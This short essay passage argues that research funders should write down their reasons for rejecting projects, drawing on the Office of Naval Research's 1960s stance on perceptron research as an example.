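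Writing down why a project was turned down would also help funders deal with applicants who want one more year. If the recorded reason was that the project lacked a training method, the applicant would have to show that someone had found one or had a new idea for finding it. Enthusiasm and the memory of other famous comebacks wouldn't be enough. Other funders and students would also benefit, since they often treat a large funder's rejection as a judgment about the idea. In the 1960s, the Office of Naval Research could have told them that it saw no practical use for a large perceptron with the hardware of the time. That would have been true, and it would have left multilayer networks an open question.
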